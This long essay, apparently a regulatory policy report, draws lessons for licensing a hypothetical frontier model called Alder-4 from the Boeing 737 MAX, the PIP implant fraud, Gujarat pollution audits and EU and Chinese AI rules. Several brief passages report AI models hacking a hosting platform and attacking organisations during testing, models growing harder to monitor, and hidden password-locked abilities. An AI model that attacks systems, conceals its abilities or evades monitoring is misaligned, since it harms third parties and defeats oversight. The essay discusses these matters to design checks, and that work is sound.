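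On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA to ask if Boeing could remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it when he sent the email. In January 2017, he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another document, which listed the differences between the two aircraft for training. The FAA board that assessed training therefore had too little information about MCAS to judge what pilots needed to learn.

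Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", as Airline Weekly noted in *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements about motive therefore deserve some caution. But its account of MCAS draws heavily on Boeing's emails and presentations, and the nonpartisan joint review reached similar conclusions about what was missing from the certification documents.

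### False statements, omissions and scattered facts

Boeing lying to the FAA explains only some of what went wrong, although people often summarise the case that way. A check designed to catch lies would have missed much of the rest.

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States but agreed to defer prosecution. In the agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group. According to the agreed facts, the pilots learned around November 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, and they concealed this from the group. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines and $243.6 million of it as a criminal penalty. The company's admission did not establish that the chief technical pilot was personally guilty, and a jury acquitted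 him of fraud in 2022.

Boeing also gave customers false information about a warning light. The MAX's approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. A year after the discovery, it gave Lion Air, the airline that suffered the first crash, a manual that described the alert as if it worked. An authority could have caught the fault by testing a finished aircraft against the approved design.

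Boeing recorded the ten-second simulator result in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, and at least four delegated employees knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share the document. The FAA had received only a summary of the hazard analysis, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files. To find the result, the FAA would have needed either a right to those files and time to read them, or a law that required Boeing to disclose it.

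Labeling MCAS as part of the Speed Trim system is harder to classify, because the label was technically correct. Boeing also points out that it repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and described it as new. Even if each statement was true, the overall presentation could have made MCAS look less important than it was. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on other features of the MAX but none on MCAS.

The FAA also failed to combine what it already knew. Boeing says it repeatedly told the agency that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and FAA staff observed the new version during test flights. The joint review concluded that the information had gone to "disconnected groups", which made its implications hard to recognise. It recommended that the FAA refuse any application that scatters the description of one function across several documents. An AI authority could make the same mistake if its security testers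 knew that Alder-4 could run code unattended, while the lawyers drafting its licence thought it only answered questions.

### The 2020 Act and what followed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Companies seeking approval for an airliner must now give the FAA safety-critical information without being asked. This includes details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and of any failure the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. The first category covers MCAS, and the second would probably cover the simulator result. Companies must also describe systems like MCAS in their flight manuals and report new information or design changes that would materially alter an earlier submission.

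A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The penalty alone would hardly deter a manufacturer that stood to lose $400 million on a single contract. The FAA's power to withhold or revoke the certificate is a greater threat.

The Act keeps delegation but restricts it. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and those employees may speak to the agency directly. The Act makes it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to harass or threaten them to influence their work. It also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. Under that rule, the FAA would have had to consider whether it was realistic to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds.

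These reforms mostly concern the approval of designs, and the next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off, though nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair, but Boeing could not produce a record of the removal. Studying the design would not have revealed the missing bolts, because the aircraft did not match its design.

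The FAA limited MAX production after the accident. It had already stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with FAA staff issuing them in the other weeks. This keeps FAA inspectors in practice and lets them regularly compare their findings with Boeing's, so it may be a better model for an AI authority than delegating everything or nothing.

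The criminal case ended without a conviction. In May 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. The department then agreed not to prosecute, and Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. Many victims' families objected, but the judge dismissed the case in November 2025, more than eight years after the FAA certified the MAX. An authority that relies on prosecution to deter false applications may have to wait years for a result.

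### When an approved product changes

The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design has to show that the changes, and the areas they affect, comply with the regulations. It doesn't have to reassess everything else, and some parts can follow older versions of the rules. For example, the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that it would be impractical and too expensive to give the MAX a modern system for displaying and prioritising warnings to the crew.

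There is a good argument for reusing approvals. Parts that have flown safely for decades come with better evidence than any new test could provide, and repeating old work would take staff away from whatever is new. The joint review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked well for self-contained changes. It worked less well when a change interacted with unchanged parts. Boeing hadn't changed the sensor that MCAS used, and MCAS didn't affect how the sensor worked, so the rule gave nobody a reason to check it again. But a false reading from the sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down. The joint review recommended checking areas that affect a change as well as areas affected by it.

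Boeing had also used a version of MCAS on a military refuelling tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls. The FAA could therefore learn little about the MAX from the tanker's safety record.

Suppose an authority licenses Alder-4 to search the web and answer questions. Alder then releases an update that lets the system make payments too, but doesn't change the search tool. Under a rule like the FAA's, Alder would test the payment feature, and the search tool would keep its old approval. But a fraudulent web page that once led to a wrong answer could now lead Alder-4 to send someone's money to a criminal.

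It is also harder to tell what a change leaves unaffected in an AI model than in an aircraft. Fitting new engines doesn't alter the seats, but training meant to make a model better at programming might change how it answers questions about poisons. The authority could therefore rerun the automated tests on every version, and save the slower tests by human experts for updates that give the model new tools, let it act with less supervision or weaken its safeguards.

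The authority should also compare each new version with the one it originally approved. If it compares each version only with the previous one, and allows each update to raise the rate of dangerous answers by 10%, ten updates could multiply that rate by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰).

Changes during the review need similar treatment. The authority can identify the model it tested by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that will almost certainly change if the files do. It would have to record the instructions, tools and filters separately, since Alder can change those without changing the model. Alder should report every change to one official who knows which tests and licence conditions depended on the earlier version. If Boeing had reported the MCAS redesign to such an official in March 2016, the official could have stopped the FAA from agreeing to remove MCAS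 from the pilots' manual.

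## Checkers paid by those they check: French breast implants and Indian factories

Boeing's own employees judged, on the FAA's behalf, whether the MAX met the rules. More commonly, the manufacturer chooses and pays a separate company to do the checking. The European Union uses this arrangement for many medical devices, which private firms called notified bodies assess before sale. The EU's AI Act also gives notified bodies a role. Some American bills would have private "independent verification organisations" check AI developers.

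A checker paid by the company it checks may lose that client if it gives a failing result, and one known to be lenient may attract more clients. A French scandal over breast implants shows how badly such checks can go wrong. An experiment in India measured what happened when researchers and a regulator changed who chose and paid the checkers.

### What the certifier looked at

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, sold silicone breast implants under a European certificate. *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, a report that the French health authorities DGS and Afssaps compiled after the scandal, explains that a manufacturer could choose any notified body in Europe. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

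TÜV audited PIP's quality system, meaning its written procedures for making and inspecting implants. From 2003, when the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, a notified body also had to examine the design file, which described the product and its materials. If both were satisfactory, the notified body issued certificates, and the manufacturer declared that its product complied and put the CE mark on it. The notified body then audited the manufacturer again, usually once a year. It sent its reports to the manufacturer, and the law required it to send them to the health authorities only if they asked.

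None of this required anyone to test a finished implant. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* records that TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. So it had checked a product description and a set of procedures, but not whether PIP was selling the product it had described.

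PIP used an unauthorised gel from late 2002, according to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases. Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) describes it as low-grade industrial silicone, which PIP passed off as a much more expensive medical product. A French appeal court, the Cour d'appel (2021), found that PIP hid its home-made gel whenever the certifiers came for their annual audit. PIP had time to do this because it knew when they were coming.

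PIP didn't hide its purchases as well. The Cour de cassation noted that PIP bought too little approved gel for the implants it was making, and in 2004 bought none. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices from the only approved supplier add up to 10 tonnes, the other 20 must have come from somewhere else.

TÜV didn't uncover the fraud. *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013), by the French medicines agency ANSM, attributes the discovery to reports from a surgeon and a growing number of incidents with implants already in patients. The agency, then called Afssaps, noticed a rise in ruptures in late 2009. According to its *Topical report on PIP silicone gel:prefilled implants* (2011), it also received a tip-off. After several fruitless exchanges with PIP, the agency's inspectors visited the factory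 from 16 to 18 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. The agency suspended sales on 29 March, more than seven years after the fraud began.

About 30,000 French women had PIP implants, and more than 18,000 of them had the implants removed by 2018, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. Tens of thousands of women in other countries also had them. France's cancer institute found no higher risk of cancer than with other brands, but patients risked earlier ruptures and further surgery.

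The FDA refused to approve PIP's implants in 2000, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the French agency failed to act on this. The refusal was a good reason to pay closer attention to the company, although it came before the period of fraud that the French courts identified and so wasn't evidence of the substitution.

### When a certifier has to look harder

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at the delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when there was no reason for suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the medical devices directive required.

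In its 2017 *Schmitt* ruling (C-219/15), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But the directive gave them the power to do all of these things, and if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take every step necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that the purpose of certification was to protect patients. It left the question of whether an injured patient could sue the certifier to national law.

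This rule is weak because a certifier has to investigate only after it sees a warning sign, and many warning signs are in records it doesn't have to open. TÜV would have had to compare PIP's gel purchases with its production to learn that the company was buying too little. A certifier worried about liability might even prefer not to see such records.

The French courts took ten years to partly close this gap. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that several appeal courts reached very different results in 2021. The Paris court held TÜV partly liable, and TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the ruling contradicted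 both *Schmitt* and a recent judgment from Versailles.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV was liable. Unlike the German courts, it had findings that the auditors had checked orders for raw materials and had access to accounts that showed the missing gel. The auditors had also recorded large, recurring departures from the approved procedures for sterilisation, incident reports and complaints. These were the warning signs that *Schmitt* required, and they justified a surprise visit. Instead, auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary played down the problems and recommended that PIP keep its certificate, while growing steadily closer to the company.

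The court still sent parts of the litigation back, because the lower courts had contradicted themselves about dates. The Paris court had ruled that TÜV needed to make surprise visits only from September 2006, although it had also found that the purchases were already suspicious in 2004. In another case, the appeal judges had blamed TÜV for certification from April 2001, although they dated the fraud to late 2002. An AI authority could avoid some of these arguments by listing the records that a checker must compare even when nothing looks wrong.

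In September 2013, before the *Schmitt* ruling, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies add unannounced audits to their other checks. The recommendation wasn't binding, and after the ruling Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty about whether these audits were still needed. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted two months after *Schmitt* and in force for most devices from 2021, made them compulsory. As adopted, it required an unannounced audit at least once every five years and made the notified body test a sample of devices during it. Under that rule, TÜV would have made at least one unannounced visit while PIP was using the wrong gel.

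The appeal court that described the hidden gel thought a surprise visit would inevitably have exposed the fraud. The French health authorities were less sure. Their report, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin, called the deception "particularly elaborate", so PIP might have fooled even an inspector who arrived without warning. The inspectors who caught PIP in 2010 already knew about ruptured implants and had received a tip-off. A surprise visit probably works best when the inspector has compared the records beforehand and knows what to look for.

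### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The PIP case can't show how much it mattered that PIP paid TÜV. The auditors grew closer to their client, as one would expect from a conflict of interest, but they may simply have been careless. Measuring the effect of payment would require changing how some auditors are paid and comparing their results with those of auditors whose pay arrangements stayed the same.

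Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, came close to doing this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

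The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 into a treatment group at random and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment group, they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
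- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some factories in the control group. The auditors there didn't know this would happen. Across all pollutants, about 44% of the engineers' readings broke the legal limit, but the auditors had reported violations in only about 16%.

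The auditors also often reported numbers just below the limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors were most likely making the numbers up, because if factories had been adjusting their emissions to stay just within the law, the engineers would have found the same cluster.

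Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly in the treatment group, which is strong evidence that the new arrangement changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting more honest firms. Some false reports continued, and suspiciously many particulate readings were still just below the limit.

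The effect on pollution was smaller and less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the estimated reduction was due to a few extremely dirty factories in the control group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

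Better information probably led only the worst polluters to clean up because they were the ones the regulator was likely to punish. When its own inspectors found a factory slightly over the limit, the regulator seldom threatened closure or cut off the power. When they found pollution over ten times the limit, it took one of these steps more than 70% of the time.

### Which change made the difference?

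The treatment group got all of these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the changes separately, and they had reason to expect the changes to depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody repeats their readings, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when some readings are repeated. And a randomly assigned auditor still can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

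The evidence about individual parts of the treatment is weaker. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but only if nothing else changed then. Auditors in the control group also reported more accurately if engineers had recently repeated readings at one of their clients. Neither the bonuses nor the repeat readings were randomly assigned on their own, so I would treat both results as clues.

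A legislature that set up a central pool to pay AI auditors, but still let developers choose them, could not cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence that its scheme would work. The researchers put the cost of the full package at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

Surprise visits served different purposes in the two cases. Catching PIP required one because the manufacturer was hiding the gel from TÜV's auditors, and could have hidden it from a second team that came by appointment. In Gujarat, even factories in the treatment group knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. But the engineers who checked the auditors' work arrived unannounced, which made it risky for auditors to invent readings. An authority that fears developers will hide things and auditors will invent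 results needs to visit the developer unannounced and check the auditor's work.

### From smokestacks to AI models

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, and that the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors over a longer period. With AI, it also isn't always clear what repeating a measurement would mean.

The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same outlet, with the same equipment. Pollution varies from day to day, but the random differences should average out over many readings, so a consistent gap points to a biased auditor. Some claims about AI can also be checked by repeating the measurement. If Alder reports that Alder-4 refused 95 of 100 dangerous questions, an engineer can put the same questions to the same version with the same settings and count the refusals.

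Suppose an auditor reports that Alder-4 can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a second auditor, with better prompts and another month to try, gets it to help. The first auditor may have been dishonest, but may also have been less skilled or had less time. Two auditors checking a factory are supposed to take their samples at the same outlet, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent.

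Paying AI auditors for accuracy could backfire. In Gujarat, accuracy meant agreement with the engineers. If the authority paid AI auditors for agreeing with a second team, an auditor who found a danger that the second team missed would lose money. Auditors would learn to run only the standard tests. A better scheme would pay for agreement only on tests with a fixed procedure, and separately reward an auditor for any new danger that the authority can reproduce from the auditor's notes. This still leaves no good way to reward an auditor who searches hard and finds nothing.

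An auditor who does few audits is less likely to face a repeat check. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked again, an auditor who files ten false reports has about an 89% chance of facing at least one repeat check (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while one who files two has a 36% chance. There are only a few frontier developers, so an AI auditor might do just two audits a year. The authority should therefore repeat part of every audit. It may also want to assign auditors for longer than a year, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

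The lessons from PIP are easier to apply. The authority can buy access to Alder-4 through an ordinary customer account, without telling Alder, and check whether customers are getting the model the auditors tested. It can also compare Alder's purchases with its claims, as TÜV could have done with the gel. If Alder's bills show that it paid for 100 million hours of chip time, but its application accounts for only 60 million hours of training, testing and customer use, Alder may have a model it hasn't mentioned. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as abandoned experiments or idle chips, but the authority should ask for it before granting a licence.

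## AI rules in force: certification in the European Union and filing in China

Laws in the European Union and China require checks on some AI systems before the public can use them. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires a conformity assessment for AI in sensitive areas such as recruitment and face recognition, in which either the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) or an outside body establishes that the system meets the legal requirements. China requires companies to file public chatbots and similar services with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

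Chinese authorities have approved hundreds of services since their system began operating in 2023. The European assessments have not begun, and they will cover a frontier model only when someone builds it into a system for a high-risk use. Most of the evidence on Europe is therefore about what checkers will be allowed to do, while the evidence on China also includes some information about what checkers have done.

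### Which systems Europe will assess

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk. Annex III lists eight high-risk areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift.

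Suppose Alder builds a tool on Alder-4 that ranks job applicants. Employment is on the list, but Alder would assess the tool itself, under a procedure in Annex VI called internal control. It would check that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and monitoring) meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows that the tool does too, and that Alder designed and monitors the tool as the documentation describes. Alder would then sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the tool and enter it in an EU database, without anyone outside the company having to examine the tool first.

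The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, confirms that biometrics is the only area in Annex III that can require an outside assessment. A company that makes face recognition software can still assess its own software if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If those standards don't exist yet, or the company has applied only some of them, it must have a notified body assess the software under Annex VII.

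AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure for that product. If a notified body already has to examine a medical device, it will examine the device's AI in the same assessment. If the law lets manufacturers assess their own products, they can still do so when a product contains AI, provided they have applied standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

A provider whose system has a use on the list can also conclude that the system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. As in Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme, the developer's own judgement then determines whether the stricter rules apply. The Act requires such providers to register their systems. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, and Amnesty International's *Open Letter* welcomed moves by the Parliament and Council to restore it. The final text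 keeps the registration but removes two items from each entry, including a short summary of the provider's reasons, so the public will see which exemption a company claims but not why it thinks it qualifies.

Most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready, so the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

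A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If Alder releases its recruitment tool in November 2027, it will avoid an assessment that a competitor releasing a similar tool a month later would face. The exemption probably matters less for AI than for most products, because developers change their models often.

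### What a notified body may demand

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the steps of the outside assessment. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it hasn't sent the same application to another. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data.

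The notified body can also ask for more evidence or further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the model's parameters (the weights) only on a reasoned request, after it has tried all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity and found them insufficient.

This order makes sense for a face recognition system. A checker can test it with photographs, and flaws in the data, such as too few dark-skinned faces, often explain flaws in the results. The order would suit a frontier model less well. If a developer had hidden an ability behind a password, experts with access to the weights might bring it out through further training. But a notified body would get that access only after showing that its ordinary tests were insufficient, and if the ability were well hidden, those tests would seem adequate.

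If the system fails the assessment, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying. After certification, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment.

Notified bodies for AI will have to do more than TÜV did at the French implant maker PIP. They must run their own tests when the provider's evidence is inadequate, and they have a right to enter the premises where the provider develops and tests the system. But Annex VII requires only "periodic audits", none of which has to be unannounced, and the provider normally still chooses and pays the notified body.

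The 2026 amendments change who is responsible for the outside assessment of a small group of AI systems, mostly biometric ones. When a system needs such an assessment and a company has built it on its own general-purpose model or into a very large online platform, responsibility passes to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the job immediately for doing it badly. This is closer to the Gujarat experiment, in which factories couldn't choose their auditors, but the provider still pays the notified body directly, whereas the Gujarat auditors were paid from a central pool.

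### General-purpose models need no permission

Alder can release Alder-4 in Europe as a general-purpose model without a certificate or anyone's consent. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of such a model must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

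Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets this threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

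Most large developers show how they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

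Under the safety chapter, a company sends the AI Office a model report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model and its behavior, the risks the company identified, the tests it ran, the safeguards it chose and its reasons for believing that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The report is close to a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

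The company has to deliver the report by the time it puts the model on the market. It may deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and provides an interim report first. The AI Office may therefore have no time to check the report before customers start using the model, and the company doesn't have to wait for the office's answer.

### What happens if a developer misleads the Commission

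The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

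The Commission normally starts by asking a model provider for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission must warn the provider in each request about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model.

Fines for false answers deter less when an honest answer would also be expensive. For high-risk systems, the maximum fine for misleading an authority or a notified body is generally €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for breaking most of the other rules. Suppose Alder has a turnover of €10 billion, and an honest answer would reveal a breach that leads to the maximum fine of €300 million. If Alder lies and the authority finds out, Alder pays both maximum fines, a total of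 €400 million. Considering only the fines, lying is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 75%.

For general-purpose models, the 3% limit also applies to fines for misleading answers. If the Commission could impose both fines in full, lying would be cheaper than telling the truth only if the chance of discovery was below 50%. A developer that lies also risks damaging its reputation and losing the European market, but fines still can't replace checks that make discovery likely.

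### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

Accounts of these requests appear to differ on whether companies must answer them, which affects how much the requests can achieve. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and describes such requests as legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he probably saw some of the requests. Under the parallel rules for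 AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for replying with false information.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

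Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies around the turn of the year. The Commission itself said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts some research activities, and the incidents happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

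All of this relies on companies to describe what happened on their own computers. The Commission has acknowledged this weakness. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models without relying solely on what providers tell it. The Commission has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who were crucial in the Ranbaxy and Volkswagen cases.

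### How filing works in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with regulators if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators read this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to file. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model usually goes through a shorter registration.

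If Alder wanted to offer Alder-4 in Shanghai through a local company, that company would first assess the service itself or hire someone to do so. It would send the assessment to the CAC's local office, along with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It would also give officials access to the service so they could try their own questions. If the local office was satisfied, it would pass the application to the national CAC, which would review it again and issue a filing number.

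Chinese law calls this procedure a filing, but it works as a licence because a company can't legally offer the service to the public without filing. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and the list has kept growing.

China's regulator, the CAC, tests models itself, and Europe has no equivalent yet. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company consulted others in the industry, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months.

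Penalties for failing to file can be mild. In 2024, a district internet office in Chongqing gave a warning to a company that had offered a chatbot without filing it. The CAC's public lists include only services that passed, so outsiders cannot tell how many it has refused.

### The Chinese pass marks

Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the Interim Measures govern the services directly, while technical documents supply more specific and practical requirements. The most influential of these has been TC260-003, which a national standards committee published in February 2024. It contains these pass marks for a company's assessment of its own service:

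| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
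| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The test questions have to cover 31 risks. Eight of these are violations of "core socialist values", a heading that covers terrorism and obscenity as well as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. TC260-003 also mentions longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no test for them.

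The pair of tests in the last two rows of the table is a good idea for any authority. A developer could pass a refusal test alone by making its model refuse almost everything. The second test prevents this by asking questions the model should answer. Some cover sensitive subjects, such as China's political system and history, that a nervous developer might block entirely.

The samples are large enough to catch a company that reports honestly but is well short of the standard. If 3% of the training data were unacceptable, a random sample of 4,000 items would contain about 120 bad ones, and the chance of finding 80 or fewer, which is needed to pass, would be below one in a thousand. But a company can still pass with a lot of bad data, since 2% of a billion documents is 20 million.

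The samples give much less protection against a company that runs a test repeatedly and reports the best result. Suppose a model refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse. If the company draws 300 questions at random from a very large bank, the model has about a 10% chance of reaching the required 95% by luck. If the company draws ten separate samples, the model has about a two in three chance of passing at least once. The company also decides which answers count as acceptable. When officials put their own questions to the model, the company can't select the result.

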